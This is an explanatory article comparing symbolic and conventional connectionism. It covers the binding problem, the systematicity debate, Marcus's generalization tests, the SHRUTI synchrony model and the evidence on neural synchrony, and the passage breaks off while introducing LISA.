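# Dedicated mechanisms for symbol processing in neural networks: symbolic connectionism and conventional connectionism compared

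## What it takes for a network to process symbols

Connectionism is an approach in cognitive science and artificial intelligence that models thinking with artificial neural networks, which are large collections of simple units that pass activity to one another along weighted connections. An older tradition models thinking as the manipulation of symbols, much as a computer program manipulates expressions. A symbol here is a pattern that stands for something else, and a symbol system has rules for combining symbols into larger structures. The meaning of a structure depends on its parts and how they fit together. For example, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same words but mean different things.

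Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether neural networks can handle symbolic structures and what they would need to do so. In conventional connectionism, a network's knowledge lies only in the learned weights of connections between simple units, and the designer builds no part specifically for symbols. In symbolic connectionism, a name that the psychologist Keith Holyoak used in 1991, the designer adds a dedicated mechanism, meaning a component, operation or signal intended to let the network represent or process symbols. Researchers disagree about whether such a mechanism is necessary.

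### Units, weights and training

A single unit does very little. It multiplies each incoming activity by the weight of the connection it arrives on, adds up the results, and turns the sum into its own activity by a fixed function $f$:

$$a_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of sending unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$. In a feedforward network, activity flows only from input units, through one or more layers of hidden units, to output units. A localist representation uses one unit for each concept, while a distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units that also serve other concepts.

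Networks of this kind usually learn by error correction. The weights start at random values; a training program presents an input, compares the output with a target, and nudges every weight so as to shrink the difference. Back-propagation, the standard procedure, carries the error backwards through the hidden layers. The designer sets no targets for the hidden units, so, as Smolensky, in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, pointed out, training itself settles what they compute. For a weight leading into an output unit, the psychologist Gary Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, gives the rule as

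$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(t_j - a_j)\,a_j(1-a_j)\,a_i$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate, $t_j$ is the target for output unit $j$, and the factor $a_j(1-a_j)$ comes from the S-shaped activation function that most such networks used. A good deal will turn on what this equation leaves out.

Processing a sequence requires some memory of what came before. After each word, Jeffrey Elman's simple recurrent network of 1990 copies the activity of its hidden units into context units, which feed back into the hidden layer at the next word. The network's response to "loves" can then depend on whether "John" or "Mary" preceded it. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a later and stronger recurrent design, add gates that control what the network keeps.

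Attention is the central operation of the transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. At each position in a sequence, learned weights turn the local activity into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another position's key fixes how much of the other position's value flows in:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

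The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the length of a key, and the softmax function turns each row of match scores into positive proportions that sum to one. The network computes these proportions anew for each input, so it routes information differently from one input to the next even though its weights stay fixed.

### The binding problem

In a network with one unit each for John, Mary and loving, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" activate the same three units, so the activity does not show who loves whom.

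A relation such as "loves" has roles (lover and beloved) and fillers, the things that occupy those roles. Binding means recording which filler occupies which role, and the binding problem is the difficulty of doing this in a neural network. A computer program can do it easily by moving the symbol for John into the first or second slot of an expression, but a network's units, like neurons, are fixed in place.

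Distributed codes make the problem worse. In an example from Marcus, Arthur is a pattern over units 1 and 2, Victoria over 3 and 4, Penny over 1 and 3, and Mike over 2 and 4. Activating Arthur and Victoria together turns on all four units, and so does activating Penny and Mike together. Christoph von der Malsburg named this the superposition catastrophe in 1981.

Reasoning depends on correct bindings between roles and the things that fill them. In *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture*, the psychologists Holyoak and Hummel (2000) use the rule that if one person loves a second, and the second loves a third, then the first is jealous of the third. If John loves Mary and Mary loves George, then John is jealous of George. A general resemblance between the facts and the rule might suggest that somebody is jealous of somebody, but it cannot settle who is jealous of whom.

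They also describe a network that failed in this way. Mark St. John trained his Story Gestalt model on a million short texts in which a person decided to go somewhere and then drove there. When he tested it with a text in which George decided to go to the airport, the model typically filled in the restaurant or the beach as his destination, because those were the destinations in its training examples. This failure in one model from 1992 doesn't show that every network must fail in the same way.

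### The conjunctive code and its cost

A network can distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John" without any binding mechanism if it uses a conjunctive code, in which a separate unit or pattern stands for each combination of role and filler. In Holyoak and Hummel's version, unit A stands for John as lover, B for Mary as beloved, C for Mary as lover and D for John as beloved. Units A and B together represent "John loves Mary", and C and D together represent "Mary loves John". Some parts of the brain probably use a similar code. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus cites recordings by Patricia Goldman-Rakic and colleagues of neurons that respond most strongly when a particular object appears in a particular position.

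A simple conjunctive code needs one unit for each combination of role and possible filler, so 4 roles and 128 fillers take 512 units. That might be tolerable if fillers were only names, but a filler can also be a phrase such as "the boy on the corner", and the number of possible phrases is unlimited.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had developed the point further in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They consider a mind that believes both that John loves Mary and that Bill hates Sally. If it has units for John-as-agent, Mary-as-patient and so on, the same units are active as when it believes that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Finer units, such as one for being the agent of a loving of Mary, would fix this, but the number of primitive units then grows towards the number of sentences in the language. Even then, the code cannot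 distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

A less obvious problem is that the code has no single representation of John. Units A and D share only the label that the modeller writes beside them, so what the network learns about John as lover does not carry over to John as beloved. The code lacks role-filler independence, the property that a filler is represented in the same way whatever role it occupies.

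The loss shows up in behaviour. *Training neural networks to encode symbols enables combinatorial generalization* (Vankov and Bowers, 2019) describes a test of Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut's recurrent model of short-term memory. The model repeated lists of six letters correctly about half the time, as people do, including lists that were not in its training. But its training had included every letter in every position. When Bowers and two colleagues withheld some letters from some positions during training, the model did poorly on lists with those letters in those positions. For example, if A had never come first, it did poorly on lists that began with A. It had failed at combinatorial generalization, the correct handling of new combinations of familiar elements. Botvinick and Plaut replied that people with the same training would fail too. Vankov and Bowers find this reply hard to defend,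 because Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported similar failures in 2018 for LSTM networks on a task that people plainly can do. An LSTM trained on "run" and "left" only in other combinations could not carry out "run left".

### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about the number of units rests on a more general one. English speakers who understand "John loves the girl" can always understand "the girl loves John" too. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might understand only one of them, having memorised one entry and skipped the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property of speakers' understanding systematicity, and they hold that thought has it as well, so anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.

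People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by saying that the two thoughts consist of the same parts, put together by the same rules, so whatever enables a person to have one also enables them to have the other. A symbol system has this feature by construction, because the expression "A and B" literally contains the expression "A". In a network, a node that the modeller labels "A and B" sends activity to the node labelled "A" but does not contain it, so one could build a network with the first node and without the second. Similarly, one could build a mind that can represent John loving the girl but not the girl loving John.

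A connectionist might answer that the networks in our heads happen to have both nodes. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that the theory can't just stipulate this, but must also include a mechanism that enforces it. They knew of one such mechanism, a symbol system, and did not object to building it out of a network. Connectionism would then describe how the brain implements symbols, much as electronics describes how a computer runs a program. *Systematicity redux* summarizes the dilemma: either connectionism fails to explain systematicity, or it explains it by implementing the architecture it was meant to replace.

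Fodor and Pylyshyn want an explanation of why minds that can handle only one of the two sentences never occur. Training a network until it handles both does not by itself provide one, because the same network could have been trained on different data to handle only one. Fodor and Pylyshyn's premise that minds are systematic is hard to deny for human language. They grant that the question is empirical for animals, but they bet that systematicity is general there too, and rate that premise about as secure as any in the field. Holyoak and Hummel, who side with them, are more cautious and think the strong evidence is confined to higher primates.

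Researchers have since proposed many networks as counterexamples. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several and objects that it is generally unclear whether they meet the challenge. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* takes the odd but coherent position that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but the proposed counterexamples do not refute their conclusion.

### Marcus's identity test

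Marcus looked for something that could be tested on a computer. In the simplest version, as Holyoak and Hummel retell it, a learner is trained to respond to 1 with 1, to 2 with 2 and to 3 with 3, and is then presented with 4. A person will almost certainly say 4, but a conventional network will not.

Marcus trained a feedforward network with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units to reproduce strings of ten binary digits. It learned the task when trained on all 1,024 possible strings. He then trained it only on strings representing even numbers, which end in 0, and tested it on odd ones. Given ten 1s, it output nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of hidden layers or the order of the examples made no difference. After training on "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", a simple recurrent network likewise did not complete "a blicket is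 a" with "blicket".

The reason lies in the training equation. Suppose that each number has its own input unit and its own output unit. While the network trains on 1, 2 and 3, input unit 4 is inactive, so the factor $a_i$ is zero and the unit's outgoing weights keep their random starting values. Output unit 4 has a target of zero on every trial, so every correction trains it to stay off. Its equation contains no term for the targets or activities of output units 1, 2 and 3, so it does not learn from them that each output should copy its own input. Output units affect one another indirectly through the shared hidden layer, but Marcus argues that this is not enough, because each output unit must still learn its own mapping from the hidden units. More examples of the same sort do not help either, so a network trained on 999 words will still fail on the thousandth.

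All this assumes that many units together represent one variable and that each unit is either on or off. *Relations between Variables* describes an alternative in which a single unit represents the number by its level of activity. One connection with a weight of 1 and a linear output can then reproduce 4 or 3,252. Marcus does not count this as a success for conventional networks, because the network implements a rule. The unit is in effect a variable, its activity is the value, and the connection is an instruction to copy that value. The network also cannot learn arbitrary pairings, such as names with telephone numbers.

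Distributed features help only when every feature of the new item has appeared in training. In binary, 1, 2 and 3 are 001, 010 and 011, so a network trained on them has never seen the leftmost digit on, as it is in 4 (100). A network trained on 1, 2 and 4 has already seen each of the digits in 3. Marcus would say that 3 then lies inside the training space, where conventional networks sometimes, but not always, generalize well.

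The network's output differs from what people would say, but it is not mathematically wrong, since the rightmost digit was never 1 in the training data. Marcus's evidence about adults comes from informal questioning, which seems reliable enough here. He also cites his experiments with seven-month-old infants, who listened to made-up sentences with a pattern such as "ga na ga" and afterwards looked longer when sentences made of new syllables broke the pattern. This is good evidence that infants generalize beyond the items they have heard, but it doesn't show what mechanism they use. People also don't always generalize so freely. In a pointing task that Marcus cites, people who had adapted to distorted feedback at one location applied the adjustment less and less at locations farther away.

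Marcus stated the result for feedforward and simple recurrent networks, and for any model that trains each connection weight independently. It does not clearly cover later designs that reuse one set of weights at many positions, as attention does, although a word that never occurred in training would still start with an untrained vector. Critics of early drafts proposed a similar design, a small network that slides along the string and copies one digit at a time. Marcus answered that this was a symbolic loop built out of units. That may be right, but it changes the question from whether a network can do the task to whether its method counts as symbolic.

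### Three requirements

Holyoak and Hummel turned the difficulties into three requirements that, they argue, a network must meet to model human thinking.

1. It needs independent, dynamic binding. Dynamic means that the network can make and undo a binding in the moment, without changing connection weights, so that John can be the lover now and the beloved a second later. Independent means that binding leaves the bound things unchanged: the code for John is the same in both cases.
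2. It needs static binding in long-term memory. A momentary pattern of activity is gone when the activity stops. The network must therefore store facts in a lasting form, recognise them when they come up again, and rebuild the dynamic form on recall. A conjunctive code is acceptable for this purpose.
3. It needs distributed representations of content, so that similar things have similar codes. Without them the network cannot cope with partial matches or retrieve a memory by its resemblance to the present case.

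Many models meet one or two of these requirements. Localist networks and traditional symbolic programs lack distributed content. Most distributed networks lack independence, and Holyoak and Hummel argue that tensor products, which bind by multiplying vectors, lack it too. They reason that independence requires each unit to have a further property, besides its identity and level of activity, that can act as a tag marking which units belong together. Almost anything could serve as the tag in principle, but the only candidate they found neurally plausible was time, with units bound only when they fire together.

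Independence is the contentious requirement. Holyoak and Hummel support it with evidence that people can retrieve a whole stored fact from one of its constituents, and that they extend rules to any case. Both are facts about behaviour, and they do not immediately imply that the internal code for John must be the same in every role. A network might treat John the same way in every role while coding him somewhat differently in each. Vegner, De Souza and colleagues (2025) observe in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that much recent work conflates behaviour with representation, since Fodor and Pylyshyn argued for systematic representations but the benchmarks mostly measure systematic behaviour.

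### Two claims that need separating

Even if human thinking uses symbol structures, with parts that recur in different combinations, it does not follow that a neural network can use such structures only if somebody adds mechanisms for the purpose. An ordinary network might come to use them through training alone.

The vocabulary of the older debate makes this possibility easy to miss. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince introduced the term "eliminative connectionism" for the view that networks can explain the mind without symbol manipulation. Conventional connectionism, as defined above, refers to how a network is built. If a conventional network learned to manipulate symbols, it would not support the eliminative view, but it would show that symbol manipulation does not require dedicated mechanisms.

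Fodor and Pylyshyn argue mainly for the claim about minds. Holyoak and Hummel hold both claims, and they think something must be added to conventional networks because those networks fail to represent bindings. They also argued that a conventional network cannot even represent the identity function, except over a finite list of items. Marcus replies that the same is true of any finite computer, and he thinks the problem is learning. He argues that suitable weights exist, but that back-propagation will not find them from the examples that are enough for people. He concludes that the learner must have built-in machinery for symbols. Robert Hadley, who joined Elman and Marcus at the 1998 *Symposium on Cognitive Architecture*, took a middle position there. He proposed separate connectionist modules for most skills and a classical architecture to combine them in new ways.

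As Vankov and Bowers say, the failure of one conventional network does not show that all of them will fail, and many of the failures that motivated symbolic models came before today's tools and data sets. A single clear success would be much stronger evidence against the engineering claim than a failure is for it. But it would not show that brains lack special machinery for processing symbols, since brains may use that machinery for other reasons. Vankov and Bowers report simulations in which a change of training, with no added mechanism, was enough for good combinatorial generalization, and they limit their conclusion to the engineering claim.

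Researchers still disagree. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) grants that such structures are not built into standard deep networks, but finds that the networks' performance with language casts doubt on the old objection. Woydt, Willig and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, maintain that neural networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality.

### The machinery on offer

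Critics of conventional networks argue that something must be added for them to process symbols, but have seldom claimed that networks cannot do so in principle. Vankov and Bowers list the additions that researchers have proposed. The most popular is synchrony, in which units that belong together fire at the same phase of a repeating cycle. John Hummel and Irving Biederman used it in 1992 for recognising shapes, and Hummel, Holyoak and Leonidas Doumas later used it for analogy and for learning relations. Colin Davis's 2010 model of word reading relies on delay lines, connections that shift the timing of a signal instead of multiplying its strength. Peter Battaglia and colleagues proposed in 2018 to build structural biases into deep networks, for instance by arranging the computation as a graph of objects and relations, so that learning favours structured solutions from the start. Alexander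 Petrov and Boicho Kokinov replaced the standard unit with a hybrid that is part symbolic processor and part connectionist node. Other models have special circuits. Frank van der Velde and Marc de Kamps described neural "blackboards" for combinatorial structures in 2006, and in 2013 Trenton Kriete and colleagues modelled a circuit linking the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia, in which one region of memory can hold the address of another.

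## SHRUTI: rule-based inference by synchronous firing

A reader of *Little Red Riding Hood* learns that the wolf heard some woodcutters nearby and so decided to wait. To understand why, the reader must quickly infer that the wolf would have to approach the girl, that she would scream, that the woodcutters would hear her and come, and that they might hurt the wolf. In *From Simple Associations to Systematic Reasoning*, Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990) call this reflexive reasoning. It takes a few hundred milliseconds and may draw on millions of stored facts and rules. They concluded that the brain must follow many lines of inference in parallel, so that the time needed depends on the length of the chain of inferences and not on the number of stored facts and rules.

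They designed a network with this property and named it SHRUTI in the journal version, *From simple associations to systematic reasoning* (1993). At this speed, each step of inference has only tens of milliseconds to create new bindings, and they assumed that connection weights cannot change that fast. Permanently connecting every role to every possible filler would take too many connections, because they estimated that there are hundreds of thousands of fillers. In SHRUTI, a role and a filler are instead bound while their nodes fire in the same phase. An earlier network by Clossman (1988) had represented bindings in this way but could not apply rules to them.

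### Nodes, roles and rules

SHRUTI has one node for each entity, such as John, Mary or a particular book. Each predicate (a relation such as "give") has one node, plus another for each of its roles. The roles of "give" are giver, recipient and given object, those of "own" are owner and owned object, and those of "can sell" are potential seller and sellable object. This is a localist design, although Shastri and Ajjanagadde would replace each node with a small group of nodes to protect against noise and cell death.

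The nodes differ from the ordinary units described earlier in that the timing of their input matters. There are three types:

- A ρ-btu node (a phase-sensitive binary threshold unit) fires one short pulse per cycle, in the same phase as its input. Role and entity nodes are of this type.
- A τ-or node responds to a pulse in any phase with a pulse that lasts about a whole cycle.
- A τ-and node also fires for about a whole cycle, but only if its input has continued without a break for a full cycle.

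Each node sends only an on-or-off signal, not a name or an address, so Shastri and Ajjanagadde consider the design an extension of connectionism.

A rule is a set of links between role nodes. To encode "if someone gives a recipient an object, the recipient owns it", the designer links recipient to owner and given object to owned object. The giver has no part in the conclusion, so its node has no outgoing link for this rule. Two more links, from owner to potential seller and from owned object to sellable object, encode "owners can sell what they own". The network applies these rules without looking them up or substituting values for variables.

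### From giving to selling in two cycles

Suppose the network receives the fact that John gave Mary a book. Some outside process makes the nodes for John and giver fire together in one phase of a 10-millisecond cycle, those for Mary and recipient in a second phase, and those for the book and given object in a third. The pattern repeats every cycle, and activity spreads along the links.

| Time | Firing in John's phase | Firing in Mary's phase | Firing in the book's phase |
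|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | John, giver | Mary, recipient | book, given object |
| 10 ms | John, giver | Mary, recipient, owner | book, given object, owned object |
| 20 ms | John, giver | Mary, recipient, owner, potential seller | book, given object, owned object, sellable object |

At 10 milliseconds, owner fires with Mary and owned object fires with the book, so the network represents that Mary owns the book. At 20 milliseconds, it also represents that she can sell it. Each step preserves the phase because the delay along a link plus the response time of the receiving node equals exactly one cycle. Owner therefore fires one full cycle after recipient, when Mary fires again. The network needs no central clock, but all links must have nearly the same delay.

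The links pass on whatever phase arrives and never connect to Mary's node, so the same two rules would work for Susan, or for a person the network had never encountered, as long as that person had a node that could fire in a free phase. Marcus's networks failed at this kind of generalization when they had to copy an untrained item. SHRUTI can do this because the designer wired the rule between variables in advance. Shastri and Ajjanagadde did not explain how a network would learn such rules, but said that this was no harder than learning any other structured representation in a network. They also left open what sets up the first bindings when someone hears a sentence, though they suggested something like Francis Crick's "searchlight" of attention, which would send bursts of activity to selected groups of neurons.

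### How a stored fact detects a match

The firing pattern lasts only as long as the episode of reasoning. Long-term facts are small permanent circuits, each built around one τ-and node. For the fact that John gave Mary the book, this node receives a steady signal from the predicate node for "give". Each of the three role nodes interrupts the signal through an inhibitory link whenever the role fires. A link from John's node blocks the interruption from the giver role, a link from Mary's node blocks the one from the recipient role, and a link from the book's node blocks the one from the given-object role.

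If the query is whether John gave Susan the book, the recipient node fires in Susan's phase. Mary's node is silent at that moment, so nothing blocks the inhibition. The inhibition interrupts the signal for a millisecond, which keeps the τ-and node from firing. If the query is whether John gave Mary anything, the given-object role is silent and so doesn't interrupt the signal, while the giver and recipient roles fire exactly when John and Mary do. The signal lasts the whole cycle and the τ-and node fires. A query with John and Mary swapped activates the same entities and roles, but it fails because the giver and recipient roles fire in time with the wrong people.

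A second version of the system uses these circuits to answer questions. It starts from a query, such as whether Mary can sell the book, and checks whether the stored facts and rules support it.

SHRUTI thus satisfies the first of Holyoak and Hummel's requirements, since Mary's node is the same in every role and her bindings come and go without any change in the weights. It satisfies only part of the second, because it recognises stored facts but has no process for storing new ones. It does not use the distributed codes for predicates that the third requires. Shastri and Ajjanagadde argued that predicates sharing one pool of units could not all be active at once, which would rule out applying many rules in parallel. LISA, a later model of analogy, combines synchrony with distributed codes but loses much of this parallelism.

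### What fits into a cycle

If a cycle lasts $\pi$ and a pulse lasts $\omega$, the number of entities that the network can keep apart is at most

$$n_{\max} = \frac{\pi}{\omega}$$

Shastri and Ajjanagadde assumed a 10-millisecond cycle and a 1-millisecond pulse, which allows ten entities, and they lowered this to about seven to leave room for noise. They liked the resemblance to George Miller's estimate that people can keep about seven items in mind. The limit applies to entities, not bindings, so Mary, who filled three roles in the example using one phase, could fill three hundred without using another.

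A chain of $l$ steps takes $l\pi$, so ten steps take 100 milliseconds, whether the network holds a hundred rules or a million. But timing errors build up along the chain. With $n$ entities in the cycle, the gap between neighbouring pulses is $\pi/n - \omega$, and each pulse can drift by half of that before it runs into its neighbour. If every link can add an error of up to $\varepsilon$, the longest safe chain is

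$$l_{\max} = \frac{\pi/n - \omega}{2\varepsilon}$$

With an error of a twentieth of a pulse per link, this allows four steps with seven entities and ten steps with five. The estimate assumes that all the errors go in the worst direction, so real chains could usually be longer. Still, a network holding its full seven entities can carry out only short chains of inference about them.

The basic system also allows only one active instance of each predicate. If "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves George" are active together, the lover node fires in both John's phase and Mary's, the beloved node fires in both Mary's and George's, and nothing shows which lover goes with which beloved. This is a serious restriction, since the rule about jealousy in the previous section needs both of these instances of "loves". Stored facts do not have this problem, since each has its own circuit. Shastri and Ajjanagadde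 outlined an extension for several active instances, and Shastri later developed one with D. R. Mani. According to Sougné's *A Connectionist Model of Reflective Reasoning Using Temporal Properties of Node Firing* (1996), the number of nodes it needs grows as the square of the number of instances.

The estimate of seven entities depends on the cycle length and timing precision assumed. A 10-millisecond cycle repeats 100 times per second, which is faster than the gamma band usually proposed for binding, at roughly 30 to 80 cycles per second. Sougné takes from the physiological literature a cycle of 12 to 33 milliseconds and a window of about 6 milliseconds within which spikes count as simultaneous. In *Synchrony Unbound*, the neuroscientists Shadlen and Movshon (1999) assume a cycle of 25 milliseconds and a precision of 5 to 10 milliseconds.

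| Estimate | Cycle | Window | Entities that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shastri and Ajjanagadde | 10 ms | 1 ms | 10 |
| Sougné, slowest rhythm | 33 ms | 6 ms | 5 |
| Sougné, fastest rhythm | 12 ms | 6 ms | 2 |
| Shadlen and Movshon | 25 ms | 5–10 ms | 2–5 |

Sougné puts the limit at around ten, but his figures give that number only if the window shrinks to 3 milliseconds and the rhythm is at its slowest. The measured values give a capacity closer to four than to seven. That might be enough for ordinary conversation, which Shastri and Ajjanagadde estimate involves three or four entities at a time, but it no longer matches Miller's number.

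### Sougné's experiment

Sougné wanted to extend the model to slower, deliberate reasoning. The extension predicts that a problem becomes harder as the cycle contains more separate synchronies, because the network must either slow its rhythm or put the time windows closer together and risk confusing them.

He randomly assigned thirty people to two groups. One group read the rule that if Tom gives Gus a candy, he has given one to Lawrence too. Sougné counts six windows of synchrony for this rule: Tom, giving, candy, Gus, Lawrence, and one for "yes" or "no". The other group read a rule that began the same way but ended "then Tom has stolen money from Mary", for which he counts eight. Once participants understood their rule, they saw four statements in random order, each affirming or denying one half of it, and said what followed from each statement.

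Many people read "if" as "if and only if", so Sougné counted how many people answered all four items consistently with one of the two readings, rather than just counting correct answers. Significantly more did so in the six-window group ($\chi^2(1) = 5.13$, $p < .05$). That group also answered faster, averaging 4.9 seconds against 6.5 ($p < .005$).

The results fit the prediction, but they are weak evidence for synchrony. The eight-window rule adds another action, object and person, so almost any theory in which memory is limited would predict that it is harder. Sougné concedes that consistency may only measure difficulty and offers response time as a further measure, but response time has the same weakness. His test of response times also has 103 degrees of freedom, which implies about 105 responses from thirty people, so he treated responses from the same person as if they were independent.

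Basic SHRUTI does not make this prediction. Its predicates do not take up phases, so the two rules would need four and five entities, both below the limit of seven. But the first rule contains two instances of "give", which the basic system cannot keep active together, so that rule should be the harder of the two.

In another experiment, Sougné gave people four statements about who loved whom and asked whose love was returned. When all four people were in mutual couples, 92 percent answered correctly, in under four seconds. When only some of the love was returned, 66 percent answered correctly, in about ten seconds. So people can cope with four instances of one relation, though Sougné suggests they may do it by condensing them into a summary.

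### Recordings from the visual cortex

SHRUTI works as a network whether or not brains work in the same way. But firing time became the most popular way to mark bindings largely because it seemed neurally plausible, and most of the evidence for that came from vision. An object's colour, outline and motion activate neurons in different places, so the brain must somehow mark which of them belong together. Von der Malsburg had proposed that it does this by synchronising their spikes.

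In 1989 Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and colleagues recorded from pairs of sites in the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. When one long bar of light moved across the receptive fields of both sites (the regions of the visual field to which their neurons respond), the neurons fired in synchrony, at around 40 cycles per second. The synchrony was weaker when two separate bars moved together, and weakest when the bars moved in opposite directions. Shastri and Ajjanagadde compared the neurons that respond to one bar to the nodes in their own model for the roles that Mary fills, which also fire together. Later experiments on cats found stronger synchrony between neurons responding to the same surface and, when the two eyes saw different images, between neurons responding to the dominant image.

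Shadlen and Movshon found this evidence weak. The comparison of one bar with two at widely separated sites did most to make the idea popular, but the 1989 paper reported it for only two pairs of sites out of a much larger number. A long bar also stimulates all the neurons between the sites, which could raise the correlation without any binding. Singer's laboratory and some others found rhythmic firing at about half of their recording sites, but most laboratories found it at 2 to 5 percent. When Victor Lamme and Henk Spekreijse had monkeys view a figure against a background, pairs of neurons were no more correlated when both responded to the same region than when one responded to the figure and the other to the background.

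Shadlen and Movshon's theoretical objections bear more directly on SHRUTI. They argue that synchrony at best signals a binding that some other process has already computed. This applies partly to SHRUTI, which receives its first bindings from outside but computes the later ones itself. They also question how a neuron could tell meaningful synchrony from chance. A cortical neuron receives, on a conservative estimate, several hundred excitatory spikes for each spike it sends, so many arrive together by chance within any window of 5 to 10 milliseconds. Coincidences within 1 millisecond, the window SHRUTI uses, would stand out more. But Shadlen and Movshon knew of no biophysical evidence that cortical neurons can detect coincidences so precisely, and reports of such precise synchrony in the cortex were rare.

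Cer and O'Reilly, in *Neural Mechanisms of Binding in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, add that synchrony leaves no memory once the firing stops, that small timing errors could scramble every binding at once, and that later stages would have trouble reading the code. Suppose that "red" fires with "triangle" and then "blue" fires with "square". Over a whole cycle, a neuron that receives input from all four gets the same input as it would from a blue triangle and a red square. Special connections could make it respond to red with triangle, but that would be a conjunctive code, which synchrony was meant to avoid. SHRUTI can read its own code through the circuits around its τ-and nodes, but each circuit permanently detects one particular combination of fillers and roles. The objection is therefore fair for stored facts, but not for rules, whose links pass a phase along without having to identify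 the filler.

Their alternative is a more economical conjunctive code, in which each unit responds to several different combinations and the overall pattern settles which one is present. Consider four objects, each described on 32 dimensions with 16 possible values per dimension. One unit for every possible object would take about $10^{39}$ units. Distinguishing all the cases with binary patterns takes only

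$$4 \times 32 \times \log_2 16 = 512$$

This is a lower bound, and Cer and O'Reilly acknowledge that a fixed set of weights might not be able to produce a code this compact. They also trained a network, without synchrony, to rearrange three items into any requested order. After training on 432 of the 1,296 possible cases, it made two errors on 138 new ones. That is good combinatorial generalization, but there were only six items, and training on a third of all cases had almost certainly included every item in every position. This generalization does not match SHRUTI's ability to apply a rule to an entirely new filler.

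### Firing rate as an alternative

Shadlen and Movshon proposed a better experiment, in which a monkey would report which parts of a display belonged to the same object while researchers recorded from neurons responding to those parts. Pieter Roelfsema, who had co-authored some of the early papers in favour of synchrony, published a similar experiment with Lamme and Spekreijse in 2004. Monkeys mentally traced a curve from a fixation point to its far end and ignored a second curve. Synchrony between neurons in the primary visual cortex was equally weak whether they responded to the same curve or to different ones, and in one monkey it was absent. *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping* (2005) reported recordings from a motion-sensitive area, where the synchrony of spikes also depended little on grouping. Gamma rhythms in the local electrical field were sometimes stronger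 for grouped features, but the differences were small compared with the variation from site to site.

Roelfsema (2023) concludes in *Solving the binding problem* that synchrony has nothing to do with binding. Gamma synchrony fades to zero within a few millimetres of cortex, while the neurons that respond to the head and the legs of one animal can be centimetres apart. He also cites an experiment in which Mark Histed and John Maunsell used light to activate neurons in the visual cortex of mice. The mice detected spikes produced within a few milliseconds no better than the same number spread over 100 milliseconds. If later brain areas generally add up their input over 100 milliseconds, they would blur ten of SHRUTI's cycles together. However, artificial activation may not be a good guide to normal signalling.

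Roelfsema argues that the brain binds features by raising the firing rates of all the neurons that respond to the same object, which amounts to paying attention to it. In the curve-tracing task, the raised activity starts at the fixation point and spreads along the traced curve. When researchers silenced the visual cortex of mice just after its first response to an image, the mice could still detect a striped patch on plain grey but could no longer pick out a figure from a textured background. The later activity, which includes the raised rates, therefore seems necessary for separating figures from backgrounds.

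However, a raised firing rate can mark only one group at a time. Roelfsema counts this in favour of the theory, because people trace curves one at a time and struggle to do two tasks at once. But it means firing rate cannot simply replace phase in SHRUTI. "John gave Mary a book" needs three groups that stay separate during the inference, and a brain that used only firing rate for binding would have to process them in turn or keep them apart in some other way.

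Some researchers still defend synchrony. In *Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli*, Karimian, Roberts and colleagues (2026) argue that its dependence on distance and on the stimulus is useful, because only neighbouring neurons with similar input will synchronise. Eight people judged whether a rectangle hidden in a texture was upright or lying flat, as the researchers varied the spacing of the texture's elements and how much their contrast differed. Accuracy fell when the elements were farther apart or differed more in contrast, as the theory of coupled oscillators predicts. In a model of the visual cortex with coupling values taken from recordings in macaques, synchrony predicted people's accuracy better than two simple measures based on firing rate. But the researchers did not record from neurons in this experiment, and they note that a more sophisticated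 rate-based model might do as well.

Recordings published in January 2026 concern the same kind of grouping but do not test whether synchrony encodes it. *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow* describes neurons that respond differently depending on which side of an edge an object is on. The effect was larger when more signal flowed from the layers that receive feedback and horizontal connections to the layers that receive visual input.

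Even if Karimian and colleagues' model is right, it describes only local synchrony, between neighbouring patches of cortex that respond to similar contrasts. SHRUTI requires the nodes for Mary, recipient and owner to fire together however far apart they are, and the nodes for John and the book to fire in the same rhythm a few milliseconds earlier or later.

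## LISA and DORA: analogy and relation learning by timed firing

SHRUTI can apply a rule to any filler, but only through the exact predicates its designer linked. People also reason from situations that merely resemble the present one. In a problem psychologists have used for decades, a doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Readers can get the answer from a story about a general who captures a fortress by a similar plan, but only if they match the general with the doctor and the fortress with the tumour.

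*Distributed Representations of Structure* (Hummel and Holyoak, 1997) presents LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies), a network for this kind of reasoning. Hummel and Holyoak wanted it to keep track of roles, as a symbolic program does, and to tolerate partial matches, as conventional networks do. LISA binds objects to roles by synchronous firing, like SHRUTI, but uses distributed codes for their meanings.

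### "John loves Mary" in LISA

LISA stores each story or situation, which Hummel and Holyoak call an analog, as a set of propositions. Each proposition has its own small hierarchy of units. For "John loves Mary" the layers are, from the bottom up:

- Semantic units, which carry the meaning. John activates units such as human, adult and male, Mary activates human, adult and female, and the lover role activates units such as actor and positive emotion.
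- Object and role units, one each for John, Mary, lover and beloved. Each connects to the semantic units that describe it.
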